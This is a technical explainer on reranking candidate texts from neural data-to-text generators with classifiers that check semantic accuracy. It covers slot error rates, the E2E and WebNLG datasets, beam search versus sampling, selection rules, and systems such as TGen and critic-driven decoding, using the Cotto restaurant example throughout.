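# Reranking generated text with a semantic-correctness classifier

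## What a semantic error is and how reranking can catch it

Data-to-text generation turns structured data, such as a table, a database record or a graph of facts, into readable text, typically weather forecasts, sports and financial reports, or the replies of dialogue systems. Neural networks write more fluently than earlier templates, but they sometimes drop, add or alter a fact. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis, 2024) lists reranking among the remedies. The generator produces several texts for the same data, a second component checks each one against the data, and the system outputs the text with the fewest errors.

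A small case comes from the E2E Challenge, a competition between 62 generation systems on restaurant descriptions. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019), in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, print this input:

name[Cotto], eatType[coffee shop], near[The Bakers]

An input like this is called a meaning representation, and each attribute with its value is a slot, so this one has three. One system produced "Cotto is a coffee shop located near The Bakers", which is correct. Another produced "Cotto is a place near The Bakers", which omits the type of venue. A third produced "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers", which gives the wrong type. All three are good English, so nobody could pick out the faulty ones without seeing the input. The crowd worker who scored the texts for overall quality did see it, and still gave them 100, 85 and 82 points.

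Correctness here means faithfulness to the input, whether or not the input is true. If the real Cotto had become a pub last month, the third sentence would be true but still count as an error. If the database listed the wrong neighbour, a text that repeated the mistake would count as correct. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) uses "fact-accurate" in this sense, for text that neither omits nor hallucinates information. From here on, "semantic accuracy" means the degree to which a text states all the input facts and no others.

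### Why a probable text can omit a fact

Most systems in the Challenge were sequence-to-sequence models. Such a model has two halves. The encoder reads the meaning representation as a sequence of symbols and turns it into vectors of numbers. The decoder then writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the tokens so far, picks one, and continues until it picks a stop symbol. The probability of the whole text is the product of these step probabilities. Since products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, programs add up logarithms instead:

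log P(text | input) = Σ log P(token | earlier tokens, input)

The sum is always negative or zero, and a value closer to zero means a more probable text. It measures how well the text fits what the model has learned about what people write for such inputs, and it has no separate term for factual correctness.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "Cotto is a" the model gives "place" a probability of 0.30 and "coffee" 0.25, that "shop" is practically certain after "coffee", and that both sentences then continue with equal probability. The sentence with "place" is then more probable by about 0.18 in log-probability, so a decoder that looks for the most probable text will output it, with no penalty for the missing slot.

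Training does not reliably prevent this. The model learns to predict the next token of human-written texts, and the crowd workers who wrote the E2E texts often skipped slots themselves. Many models have an attention mechanism, which weights each part of the input at each step, but Dušek and colleagues point out that nothing in ordinary training requires the model to attend exactly once to each slot. In their human evaluation, Sheff2, a plain sequence-to-sequence system with no mechanism for checking slots, came first of 21 systems for naturalness but shared last place for overall quality. Crowd workers found only 26% of its outputs free of missing or added information.

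### Four kinds of error and one rate

*Learning from Mistakes* (2020) distinguishes four common errors in restaurant texts:

- An omission leaves out a slot of the input, as "a place" does with the coffee shop.
- An addition states something for which the input has no slot. For the Cotto input, the Challenge's own baseline system wrote "a coffee shop with a low price range", although the input has no price. Many researchers call this a hallucination.
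- A wrong value mentions the right attribute with the wrong content, for example good food where the input has bad food.
- A repetition states the same slot twice, as when a text praises a restaurant's "good ambiance" and then its "good decor".

For 20 of the 21 systems in the Challenge, crowd workers marked more outputs with missing information than with added information. The exception was a system built on hand-written templates. Researchers in image captioning, sports reporting and machine translation have mostly reported invented content instead, so which error is more common depends on the task and the data.

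The usual summary figure is the slot error rate. Dušek and colleagues, in the study of semantic noise, define it as

slot error rate = (added + missing + wrong-valued slots) / slots in the input

For the three Cotto texts this gives 0/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The rate for a whole test set is the total number of errors divided by the total number of slots, so the three texts together have a rate of 2/9, about 22%, although two of the three are faulty. A test set with a low slot error rate can therefore have a much higher share of faulty texts, especially when the inputs are long.

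Definitions also differ between papers. The Challenge report adds repetitions to the numerator. *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2015) counts only missing and redundant slots. Simple matching is enough to count them because its generator writes placeholders, which a later step replaces with the actual names and values. The matching fails for yes-or-no slots and for the value "don't care", which have no fixed wording to replace. A related measure, Slot Accuracy, is the percentage of input values that appear in the output. Vázquez and Torres (2026) still use it in *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks*. Slot Accuracy does not penalize additions, so the baseline's Cotto text scores 100% despite the invented price range.

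To count the slots in E2E texts, researchers wrote scripts of regular expressions, which are patterns for the phrases that can express each value. Dušek and colleagues checked their script by hand and found 2 mistakes in 400 system outputs, but 39 misread texts among 200 written by people. They attribute the difference to neural generators sticking to frequent phrasings. The published error rates for these small models are thus fairly trustworthy, but the script would presumably do worse on a generator that varies its wording as people do.

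### What the overlap scores measure

Alongside slot errors, nearly every paper reports overlap scores, which compare the output with reference texts written by people.

BLEU calculates the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in a reference, separately for sequences of one to four words. It combines the four shares in a geometric mean and lowers the result for outputs shorter than the references. NIST is a variant that gives rarer sequences more weight. METEOR matches single words, accepting shared stems and synonyms, and its score depends on how much of the output and how much of the reference is matched. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the output and reference have in the same order, with gaps allowed. CIDEr, designed for image captions, measures how similar the word sequences of the two texts are, giving less weight to sequences that are common throughout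 the dataset.

Word-overlap metrics do not use the meaning representation, so they can score a wrong sentence above a correct one. If the only reference is "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers", the faulty "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers" shares six of its seven words and four of its six word pairs with it. A correct paraphrase, "The coffee shop Cotto lies close to The Bakers", shares only five of nine words and two of eight pairs. Using several references per input reduces this problem but does not remove it. Vázquez and Torres compared metrics on four dialogue datasets and found that those based on meaning captured text quality better than those based on word overlap.

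### The datasets

Six datasets recur in the experiments on reranking. Two of them, WebNLG and E2E, are also the most popular in the field as a whole. Osuji and colleagues counted 24 uses of each in 90 studies from 2017 to 2022.

- BAGEL is a small restaurant set, with 404 texts for 381 meaning representations.
- E2E has 51,426 texts for 6,039 meaning representations about restaurants, built from eight possible attributes.
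- ViGGO has 6,900 texts about video games, in nine dialogue acts (the purpose of an utterance, such as informing or recommending). Juraska, Bowden and Walker (2019), in *ViGGO*, did not allow the writers to omit slots.
- WebNLG, which Gardent and colleagues (2017), in *The WebNLG Challenge*, set as a shared task, asks for a text from a set of triples, each a subject, a property and an object. According to GEM's *web_nlg* page, an input has one to seven triples from the database DBpedia, and there are about 45,000 English texts.
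- LDC2017T10 is the catalogue number of Knight and colleagues' *Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) Annotation Release 2.0* (2017). It pairs over 39,260 English sentences, by the count in the resource registry ISLRN, with graphs of who does what to whom.
- MultiWOZ consists of simulated conversations in seven domains, among them hotels, trains and taxis, and yields about 140,000 pairs of a meaning representation and a sentence.

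### From ranking for fluency to ranking for content

Generating many texts and ranking them is older than neural generation. *Generation that Exploits Corpus-Based Statistical Knowledge* (Langkilde and Knight, 1998) describes a system called Nitrogen, built on a design that Knight and Hatzivassiloglou proposed in 1995. Nitrogen uses a grammar and a lexicon to turn a meaning into a word lattice, a network in which every path from start to end is one possible sentence. For an eating event with dogs and a bone, the paths include "The dogs ate the bone" and "The bones were eaten by dogs". A lattice can hold trillions of variants, most of them clumsy, so Nitrogen picks the most fluent using statistics on word pairs from a large body of English text. These statistics rank sentences only by fluency, and the system relies on the grammar to keep them true to the input.

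Two years later, Oh and Rudnicky dropped the grammar in *Stochastic Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, so they needed another safeguard. Their travel-booking system drew words at random from a statistical model of how travel agents talk, with each word depending on the four before it. Hand-written rules then penalized each candidate for repeating a slot, including a slot that had no value in the input, lacking a required slot, or being too short or too long. The program kept the best candidate so far and stopped when one reached zero penalty or time ran out. The penalty mostly checked content and was a direct precursor to ranking candidates by slot error rate.

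Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic Language Generation in Dialogue using Recurrent Neural Networks*, used one neural network to generate candidates and another to check them. The generator was a recurrent network, which reads and writes text one token after another. The second network was trained to recognise which dialogue act and which slots a finished sentence expressed, because string matching cannot handle some slots, such as whether a restaurant allows children. On a test set with 1,848 slots, their system made no slot errors, against an average of 47.8 for the best version of Oh and Rudnicky's method. This result calls for some caution because the ranking score also included a heavily weighted count of missing and redundant slots, which is close to what the evaluation measured.

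By the time of the E2E Challenge, reranking candidates with a classifier was the most common way for entries to control content. The baseline, Dušek and Jurčíček's generator TGen, also used a reranking classifier.

### Candidates, classifier, selection rule

All these neural systems share three parts. The generator supplies the candidates, usually as an n-best list: the n complete texts it keeps for one input, in order of their probability. The classifier estimates which facts each candidate states, or in some designs whether the candidate matches the input as a whole. The selection rule combines the classifier's verdict with the generator's probability and chooses the output. For Cotto, with invented candidates and log-probabilities, the steps could look like this:

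| Candidate | Log-probability | Classifier's finding | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotto is a place near The Bakers. | −4.1 | venue type missing | 1 |
| Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers. | −4.3 | all three slots, nothing else | 0 |
| Cotto is a pub near The Bakers. | −4.9 | wrong venue type | 1 |
| Cotto is a cheap coffee shop near The Bakers. | −5.2 | price added | 1 |

Without reranking, the system outputs the first line. If it instead picks the candidate with the fewest errors, using log-probability only to break ties, it outputs the second.

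The same table shows two ways the method can fail. If the second line were not on the list, every choice would be wrong, however good the classifier. Coverage, the share of inputs whose n-best list contains at least one correct candidate, therefore limits what any reranker can achieve. The classifier can also label a wrong candidate correct, which is called a false acceptance. If it treated "place" as a mention of the coffee shop, the first line would also count as having zero errors and would be chosen for its higher probability. To separate the two problems, researchers replace the learned classifier with an oracle, which selects candidates using the same error measure as the evaluation. Any errors that this measure still detects come from the candidates.

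## Producing the candidates and choosing one

In most experiments on data-to-text reranking, the candidates come from beam search, which builds several texts side by side, one token at a time. Hargreaves, Vlachos and Emerson (2021), in *Incremental Beam Manipulation for Natural Language Generation*, split each step into three actions:

1. Expand: extend every unfinished text in the beam with every possible next token.
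2. Rank: order the results by total log-probability.
3. Prune: keep the k most probable and delete the rest.

The number k is the beam width. The complete texts left at the end form the n-best list. With a beam width of 1, the procedure becomes greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step and never revises earlier choices.

For the Cotto input, suppose again that after "Cotto is a" the generator gives "place" a probability of 0.30 and "coffee" 0.25, and let "pub" have 0.20. Suppose also that "near" follows the type of venue with probability 0.6 and "located" with 0.3. A beam of width 2 then develops like this:

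| Step | Kept | Best text deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | … place (0.30), … coffee (0.25) | … pub (0.20) |
| 2 | … coffee shop (0.25), … place near (0.18) | … place located (0.09) |
| 3 | … place near The (0.18), … coffee shop near (0.15) | … coffee shop located (0.08) |

If the rest of both sentences is practically certain, the final list ranks the faulty sentence first and the correct one second, so a reranker can still fix the output. But if "pub" had been slightly more probable than "coffee", the correct sentence would have been pruned at step 1, and no later step could have restored it.

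The lists also tend to be repetitive. According to *Diverse Beam Search* (2016), most of the finished texts come from one highly rated beginning and differ only in small ways. Twenty rewordings of "Cotto is a place near The Bakers" don't help a semantic reranker, because they all mean the same thing. Diverse beam search therefore divides the beam into groups and rewards differences between them. *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* (2016) instead ranks the continuations of each unfinished text and lowers their scores by rank. The best continuation loses a fixed amount, the second loses twice that amount, and so on, which leaves more room for continuations of other texts. *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models* (Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues, 2019) recommends generating more candidates than needed and filtering them down to a varied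 set, though the filtering is of little use if the reranker can check every candidate.

A wider beam finds more probable texts, but they are not necessarily better. When Hargreaves and colleagues ran a generator of TGen's design on the E2E test set, the most probable text scored 64.72 BLEU at width 1, 64.78 at width 10 and 63.65 at width 30. This is partly because every extra token adds a negative number to the log-probability, which favours short texts, and leaving out a slot makes a text shorter. Correcting the log-probability for length, as many decoders do, added 1.69 BLEU points in the same experiment.

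### Random sampling

A sampler draws each token at random according to its probability, as Wen and colleagues' generator did. In the Cotto example, a fifth of the draws would continue with "pub". Each text is sampled independently, so an unlucky choice in one does not affect the others. However, the list can contain duplicates and some improbable, clumsy texts.

Two settings control how much the candidates vary. Truncation removes the least probable tokens before each draw. Temperature (T) changes the relative probabilities of the rest. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. "Place" is 1.5 times as probable as "pub" at T = 1, 2.25 times at T = 0.5, and 1.22 times at T = 2. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, where a low temperature enlarges the big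 pieces and a high one makes the pieces more equal in length.

*A Bayesian Optimization Approach to Machine Translation Reranking* (2024) compares 128 candidates from beam search with 200 samples drawn with a truncation threshold of 0.02. The beam candidates overlapped heavily. They had a higher average score, but the best beam candidate for each sentence was worse on average than the best sample. A reranker needs only one good candidate, so the researchers chose sampling, which left about 178 distinct translations per sentence. Some of sampling's advantage comes from its longer lists.

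With short lists, though, beam search can do better than sampling. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) compares sets of ten answers to factual questions, and finds that plain beam search and a mixture of beam search and sampling did better than temperature sampling or diverse beam search. However, it used the answers to estimate how uncertain a model is, not to pick one.

According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, developers of conversational and creative systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) still finds it suitable for tasks with fairly predictable output length, such as translation and summarization. Describing a fixed set of slots is probably another such task.

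Raising the temperature can improve the list of candidates even when it makes a single text worse. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) reports this pattern for several tasks with checkable answers. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) tests database queries for ambiguous questions. A pool of 200 candidates covered 38.4% of the valid interpretations at a temperature of 1, and coverage peaked at 41.8% at 1.3. Small lists may not benefit. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) uses two small models to compare temperatures of 1.3 and 1.6 with a method that varies the beginning of the answer. The high temperatures generally did worse and only occasionally caught up, with 64 samples.

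Asking a language model to avoid its earlier answers does not reliably improve coverage. In *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, this instruction consistently improved coverage in evidence search but consistently reduced it in software repair.

### How often the list contains a correct text

Coverage, which research on code generation calls pass@k, is the highest accuracy any reranker can reach. *KwaiSQL* (2026), for example, uses pass@16 for the share of questions with at least one correct query among 16 samples, which is the accuracy an oracle would reach by choosing among them.

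Coverage is harder to achieve for long inputs. *Char2char Generation with Reranking for the E2E NLG Challenge* (Agarwal, Dymetman and Gaussier, 2018) describes a character-by-character generator with a beam width of 20. Its 20 candidates included a perfect text significantly less often for inputs with 7 or 8 slots than for shorter ones, although the paper gives no percentages. This is plausible because each slot adds a chance of error. If a generator states each slot correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, 86% of its texts for three slots are perfect, but only 66% of those for eight. Beam search probably worsens the problem, because similar candidates tend to lack the same slot.

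Hargreaves and colleagues studied when beam search discards good texts. They ran it on the 547 inputs of the E2E validation set with a beam width of 3, and checked after each step whether the beam could still lead to one of the human reference texts. The final beam contained a reference for only 60 inputs, or 11%. For more than half of the inputs, every reference had dropped out within the first six steps. At width 10 more references survived, but most of the losses still came early. The 11% is far too low as an estimate of how often the beam contains a correct text, since a correct text need not match a human one word for word. The timing is more informative, and suggests that most good texts are lost in the early prunings.

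Clearer numbers exist for text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a query in the database language SQL. A program can run the query and compare its result with that of a reference query. Zeng, Parthasarathi and Hakkani-Tur (2022), in *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-to-SQL Systems*, did this for 1,034 questions from the Spider dataset, using three sizes of the language model T5. The figures are percentages of questions with a correct result:

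| Model | First choice, width 10 | First choice, width 25 | Oracle, width 10 | Oracle, width 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 68.3 | 68.7 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| T5-Large | 79.4 | 79.1 | 87.1 | 88.0 |
| T5-3B | 79.3 | 79.2 | 87.3 | 88.8 |

Widening the beam hardly changed the first choice, while the oracle's accuracy kept rising slowly. Always choosing the best of ten candidates would have improved T5-Large by 7.7 points, while moving to the larger T5-3B brought no improvement.

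Question difficulty mattered as much here as the number of slots did for restaurants. The oracle raised T5-Large's score from 91.9% to 96.0% on the easiest questions and from 54.8% to 67.5% on the hardest. Reranking could therefore help most on hard questions, but a third of these had no correct candidate. Zeng and colleagues gained 2.5 of the possible 7.7 points with their rerankers. They also tried discarding queries with invalid syntax, but this did not help because the list held nothing better in any of the 23 cases where the first choice was invalid.

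Translation shows the same gap between the first choice and the best candidate. In *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking*, Setiawan (2023) varied the beam width from 1 to 32 for German-to-English translation. The first choice's BLEU score levelled off after a width of 4, but the best candidate's score rose throughout, and the gap exceeded 10 points for widths above 8. Taking half of the candidates from a second model that writes sentences from right to left raised the best candidate's score more than doubling the width with one model did.

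On another test set, the first choice from these combined lists scored 58.8, the best candidates 67.5 and the worst 41.3. A reranker made of 72 scoring models reached 60.4, and one with only five of them reached 60.3. So even the larger reranker achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain. Part of that possible gain may not be real, because an oracle that selects by BLEU also benefits from chance matches with the wording of the reference. For 10,000 sentences, generating the candidates took about an hour and a half of GPU time, and scoring them with five models took more than six hours.

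To vary its replies, a system needs several correct candidates per input. Wen and colleagues eliminated slot errors with 20 candidates when they always output the top-ranked one, but needed about 50 when they picked at random from the top five.

### Rules for choosing

Four selection rules are common in data-to-text work.

**A weighted penalty.** The system subtracts a fixed amount λ for each error from the log-probability and outputs the candidate with the highest score:

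score = log P(text | input) − λ × number of errors

Dušek and Jurčíček (2016) introduced TGen in *Sequence-to-Sequence Generation for Spoken Dialogue via Deep Syntax Trees and Strings*. On the BAGEL data, beam search without a reranker left most semantic errors in place. For the reranker, they set the error weight λ to 100, the same weight Wen and colleagues gave their slot count. Log-probabilities of candidates for the same short input rarely differ by close to 100, so with this weight the number of errors determines the ranking, and probability matters only between candidates with equal counts.

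**Ranking by fewest errors, then by probability,** produces the same result without a weight to tune. Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020), in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, use a version of this rule in their system DataTuner, which fine-tunes the language model GPT-2 and keeps a beam of five. DataTuner ranks the texts its classifier labels accurate above the rest, without counting errors, and orders the texts within each group by the generator's score.

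Agarwal and colleagues go down the n-best list in order of probability and output the first text that the classifier accepts. If it accepts none, they output the generator's top choice. They adopted this rule to avoid setting a weight. When the classifier's verdict is only yes or no, the rule always gives the same output as DataTuner's. When every candidate is faulty, it can differ from a rule that picks the text with the fewest errors. For example, if the top choice has three errors and the next candidate has one, the error-counting rule selects the second text, but Agarwal and colleagues' rule returns the first.

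**A filter that can reject everything.** The other rules always output some candidate, however bad. Challa, Upasani and colleagues (2019) wanted a system fit for a consumer product, so the one in *Generate, Filter, and Rank* applies a strict filter before ranking. If no candidate passes, the system uses a template instead. The user might then read only "Here's your weather forecast", next to a card with the data.

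Challa and colleagues tested the idea with a grammar filter on about 33,000 weather reports from four generators, each of which supplied up to three candidates per input. For 12% of the inputs no candidate was grammatical, so even with a perfect filter the system would have had to use the template for these. Ranking with a simple statistical language model alone put an ungrammatical text first in 29.4% of cases, and adding the filter reduced this to 2.4%. The share of top-ranked texts with wrong content also fell, from 8.2% to 0.75%, although the filter did not check content. The researchers warn against relying on this side effect.

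With the threshold set so that 98% of the accepted texts were grammatical, the filter accepted only 72.8% of the grammatical candidates. Such a strict threshold makes sense if a dull template does less harm than a faulty report, which depends on the product rather than the classifier.

Current text-to-SQL systems use a wider range of methods. *Data-aware candidate selection in NL2SQL translation via small separating instances* (2026) reviews the 13 distinct published systems among the top 30 entries on the BIRD benchmark. Some take a majority vote among the candidates, some train a language model to choose between two of them, and others generate tests and keep the query that passes the most. In *R³-SQL* (2026), accuracy on BIRD ranged from 67.4% to 70.8% depending on which of three methods selected from the same generator's candidates.

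### One list under different rules

Suppose the generator proposes three texts. A has a log-probability of −4.1 and one error, B has −4.6 and two errors, and C has −5.3 and none. With a correct classifier, the weighted penalty gives these scores:

| Candidate | Log-probability | Errors | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 2 | Score, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.1 | 1 | −5.1 | −6.1 | −104.1 |
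| B | −4.6 | 2 | −6.6 | −8.6 | −204.6 |
| C | −5.3 | 0 | −5.3 | −5.3 | −5.3 |

C overtakes A when −5.3 is greater than −4.1 − λ, that is, when λ exceeds 1.2. This threshold is the difference between the two log-probabilities, and it corresponds to the generator giving A about 3.3 times the probability of C. B can never win, because it is both less probable and less accurate than A.

If the classifier misses the error in A, this false acceptance lets A win on probability, and no penalty can correct it, however large.

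If the classifier instead sees the error in A but wrongly flags one in C, both have one error and A wins again. Here the rules part ways, as the last column shows:

| Rule | Classifier correct | Misses A's error | Wrongly flags C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 per error | A | A | A |
| Penalty of 2 per error | C | A | A |
| Fewest errors, then probability | C | A | A |
| First accepted, else top choice | C | A | A, as the fallback |
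| Filter, then probability | C | A | template |

In both cases of misjudgement, the first four rules output A, the text that the system would have produced without reranking, so the classifier misses a chance to improve the output but does not make it worse. Other misjudgements can make it worse. If the classifier fails to detect both errors in B and classifies the other two texts correctly, B and C count as flawless, and all five rules in the table output B, the worst text on the list.

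### Reranking before the texts are complete

All these rules apply only after the search ends, when many good texts have already been dropped. One remedy is to check texts while the decoder is still writing them, but an unfinished text may leave out information that would come later. Hargreaves and colleagues give the examples "Loch Fyne is a restaurant located" and "There is a family friendly", which lack most of the input but are not wrong.

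Incremental beam manipulation uses provisional completions to decide which unfinished texts to keep. At a few chosen steps (for E2E, after 5, 10, 15 and 20 tokens and at the end), the program completes every unfinished text greedily, and a reranker scores the completions. When the search drops unfinished texts, it starts with those whose completions score in the bottom quarter. It then discards the completions and continues from the unfinished texts that remain. The reranker was trained on candidates ranked by BLEU, so it predicts resemblance to human texts and does not directly check facts.

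These are the BLEU scores on the two test sets, with the beam width tuned on validation data for each method:

| Method | E2E | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 64.78 | 42.10 |
| Reranking the final list | 65.67 | 47.93 |
| Incremental beam manipulation | 66.71 | 47.92 |

Intervening early gained about one point over ordinary reranking on E2E and nothing on WebNLG. It did improve the candidate lists. With a beam width of 3, the final beam contained a human reference for 100 of the 547 validation inputs, up from 60.

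It is unclear whether the texts became more accurate. Two of the researchers compared the method's outputs with those of length-corrected beam search, without knowing which system had produced each text. They found no significant difference in invented or repeated content, and for 95% of the inputs neither system's text contained any. They ignored omissions because the human texts in E2E often omit slots too, so the comparison cannot show whether the method reduced omissions, the most common error.

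Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, do without a list of complete texts. Their critic is a classifier that estimates, after each token, the probability that the text so far matches the input. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a token given that the text is correct is proportional to the generator's probability for that token times the critic's probability for the text including it. In logarithms, with a weight λ for the critic, this becomes

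score(token) = log P(token | earlier tokens, input) + λ × log P(correct | text including the token, input)

The critic scores only the generator's five most probable next tokens. On WebNLG, its weight rose gradually to 0.25 over the first five tokens of the text, because the critic was unreliable on very short beginnings. At full weight, if the critic gives "pub" a 5% chance of matching the Cotto input, the score of "pub" falls by about 0.75, which roughly halves its probability relative to a token given a 100% chance. "Place" would not be penalized, since "coffee shop" could still come later. A critic of this kind should therefore be better at preventing false statements than omissions.

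The human evaluation fits that expectation fairly well. Five experts annotated outputs for 100 WebNLG inputs. Greedy decoding alone produced serious hallucinations in 40% of them, compared with 29% with each of the two best-scoring critics. A third critic, trained on texts with randomly replaced words, reduced hallucinations to 30% and omissions from 25% to 20%. One of the two best-scoring critics slightly increased omissions, to 27%. BLEU scores barely changed, and critics trained on the generator's own mistakes helped little.

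The gains come with slower generation, because checking five possible tokens at each step of a 20-token text takes 100 classifier runs, while checking five complete candidates takes five. The method also still depends on the generator, because the critic cannot promote a token outside the five most probable. Raising that number to 15 made little difference.

Harkous and colleagues tried reranking at every generation step in DataTuner but abandoned it. They report a negligible improvement in accuracy, without giving figures, and computation that grew with the length of the text. Their classifier may have been poorly suited to judging unfinished text, because it had learned to recognise errors such as missing or inserted sentences in complete texts. Lango and Dušek, by contrast, trained theirs on the beginnings of texts, and Hargreaves and colleagues completed each beginning before judging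 it. DataTuner's generator was also a pretrained language model, so its five finished candidates may already have included a correct text for most inputs, leaving little for reranking during generation to improve.

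## Classifiers that detect which facts a text mentions

All these selection rules need a way to find errors in a candidate. One family of classifiers uses only the candidate's text to identify which slots it expresses. A program then compares these slots with the input. For "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers", a correct classifier would identify a name, a pub and a neighbour, and the comparison would show that the coffee shop is missing and the pub is not in the input.

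Such classifiers need no extra annotation, because the generator's training data already pairs each text with its slots. But they also learn the mistakes in that data. If crowd workers often left out the type of venue, a classifier trained on their texts may report a coffee shop where the text mentions only "a place".

### A convolutional classifier and a backward language model

Wen and colleagues built their 2015 system for conversations about restaurants in San Francisco, using 5,193 replies written by crowd workers. They replaced most values in these replies with placeholders and, to cover the slots that string matching cannot handle, trained a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of neighbouring tokens. It works in four steps:

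1. Represent each token of the candidate as a vector of numbers.
2. Slide a set of filters along the sentence. Each filter is a short list of weights that combines a few neighbouring tokens.
3. Average each filter's results over the whole sentence.
4. Feed the averages into a final network, which predicts the type of dialogue act and whether each slot appears.

The system also contains a backward language model. The generator chooses each word from the words before it, although some phrasings depend on what comes later. Wen and colleagues therefore trained a second model on reversed sentences, which gives the probability of a finished candidate read from its last word to its first. The full score is

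score = log P(forward) + log P(backward) − classifier mismatch − 100 × slot errors

The classifier mismatch measures how many of the predicted labels differ from the input. The last term counts missing and redundant slots directly. Each such slot lowers the score by 100 points, whereas a wrong label from the classifier lowers it by at most 1. A text with an error that only the classifier detects can therefore still rank above the correct one if the two language models together make it more than about 2.7 times as probable.

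The researchers tested the system with 20 candidates per input and averaged the results over ten training runs:

| Method | BLEU | Slot errors (of 1,848) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written generator | 0.440 | 0 |
| Most similar training example | 0.591 | 17.2 |
| Oh and Rudnicky's method, version with fewest errors | 0.757 | 47.8 |
| Wen and colleagues' system | 0.777 | 0 |

Oh and Rudnicky's method used the same slot count in its score, with the same weight of 100, and the same number of candidates. The penalty alone therefore can't explain the absence of errors, so the neural generator must have supplied better candidates. One reason is a gate that switches off a slot's influence on the generator once the text has mentioned that slot, which makes repetitions less likely and the remaining slots more likely to be mentioned.

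The researchers removed the slot count from the score to measure the classifier's contribution. They report a 1.5% improvement on examples with yes-or-no slots and "don't care" values, and a smaller effect on the whole dataset. The backward model consistently raised BLEU.

About 60 crowd workers also compared the neural system's replies with those of the hand-written generator, which made no slot errors either. They preferred the neural system's top-ranked reply in 55.2% of cases, and a reply picked at random from its top five in 62.8%. Their ratings suggest that this was mainly because the neural system's replies sounded more natural.

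### TGen's vector of slots

The classifier in Dušek and Jurčíček's TGen covers every slot and carries the full penalty of 100. It uses an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory that helps it carry information across long sequences. The LSTM reads the candidate token by token and ends with a vector h that represents the whole text. A final layer then calculates one output for every dialogue act type and every slot-value pair in the training data:

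output for pair i = sigmoid(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

The weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ come from training, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision from each output, so it can report several pairs at once. These decisions form a row of ones and zeros. A second row represents the input in the same way, and the Hamming distance is the number of positions where the two rows differ.

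With only five pairs and a correct classifier, the four Cotto candidates from the first example look like this:

| Text | Name | Coffee shop | Pub | Near The Bakers | Cheap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| … a place near … | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| … a coffee shop near … | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| … a pub near … | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| … a cheap coffee shop near … | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

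After the penalty, the correct text keeps its score of −4.3, while the other three fall to −104.1, −204.9 and −105.2. The penalty for saying "pub" is twice the penalty for omitting the type of venue, because the Hamming distance counts a wrong value as one missing pair and one added pair, whereas the slot error rate counts it only once. If every candidate on a list is faulty, TGen therefore ranks a text that omits the type of venue above one that states the wrong type, which seems sensible for a restaurant guide.

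The classifier can detect only pairs that occur in its training data. If no training input had a slot for wifi, the row would have no position for it, and a candidate that mentioned free wifi could still have a distance of zero.

Dušek and Jurčíček tested TGen on the small BAGEL dataset in two versions. One wrote sentences directly. The other wrote syntax trees, which a separate program turned into sentences. The researchers counted wrong, missing and repeated information by hand in 42 sentences from each setup:

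| Decoding | BLEU, sentences | Errors, sentences | BLEU, trees | Errors, trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 52.54 | 37 | 55.29 | 20 |
| Beam of 100, no reranker | 55.84 | 32 | 58.59 | 28 |
| Beam of 5, reranker | 61.18 | 27 | 60.77 | 24 |
| Beam of 10, reranker | 62.40 | 21 | 60.93 | 25 |
| Beam of 100, reranker | 62.76 | 19 | 60.44 | 19 |

For direct sentences with a beam of 100, the reranker reduced the errors from 32 to 19 and raised BLEU by almost 7 points. Ten candidates were enough for most of this gain. The evidence for trees is weaker, because the best reranked version made only one error fewer than greedy decoding, which could easily be chance with 42 sentences.

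The generator often confused related values. For a French restaurant by the river, both greedy decoding and plain beam search produced a sentence about Italian food, but the reranker selected a candidate that mentioned French food. For a place with Japanese food and Chinese takeaway, the reranked sentence still left out the takeaway. It is unclear how many of the remaining 19 errors were due to the candidates and how many to the classifier, which was trained on fewer than 400 texts.

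### Recovering the input from the text

Yes-or-no decisions discard information about how certain the classifier was. Shen, Fried and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatically Informative Text Generation*, use the probabilities themselves. They treat a text as good if a listener could identify the input from it. Their listener is a classifier with a separate output layer for each attribute, which gives a probability for every possible value. Multiplying the probabilities of the values in the input gives P(input | text), and the score is

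score = λ × log P(input | text) + (1 − λ) × log P(text | input)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1, tuned on validation data. Suppose the listener gives "coffee shop" a probability of 0.45 for one text and 0.05 for another. With a cut-off at 0.5, a yes-or-no classifier would treat the slot as missing from both. Here, the first text has an advantage of about 2.2λ. But the product covers only attributes that are in the input, so an invented price range would apparently cost nothing.

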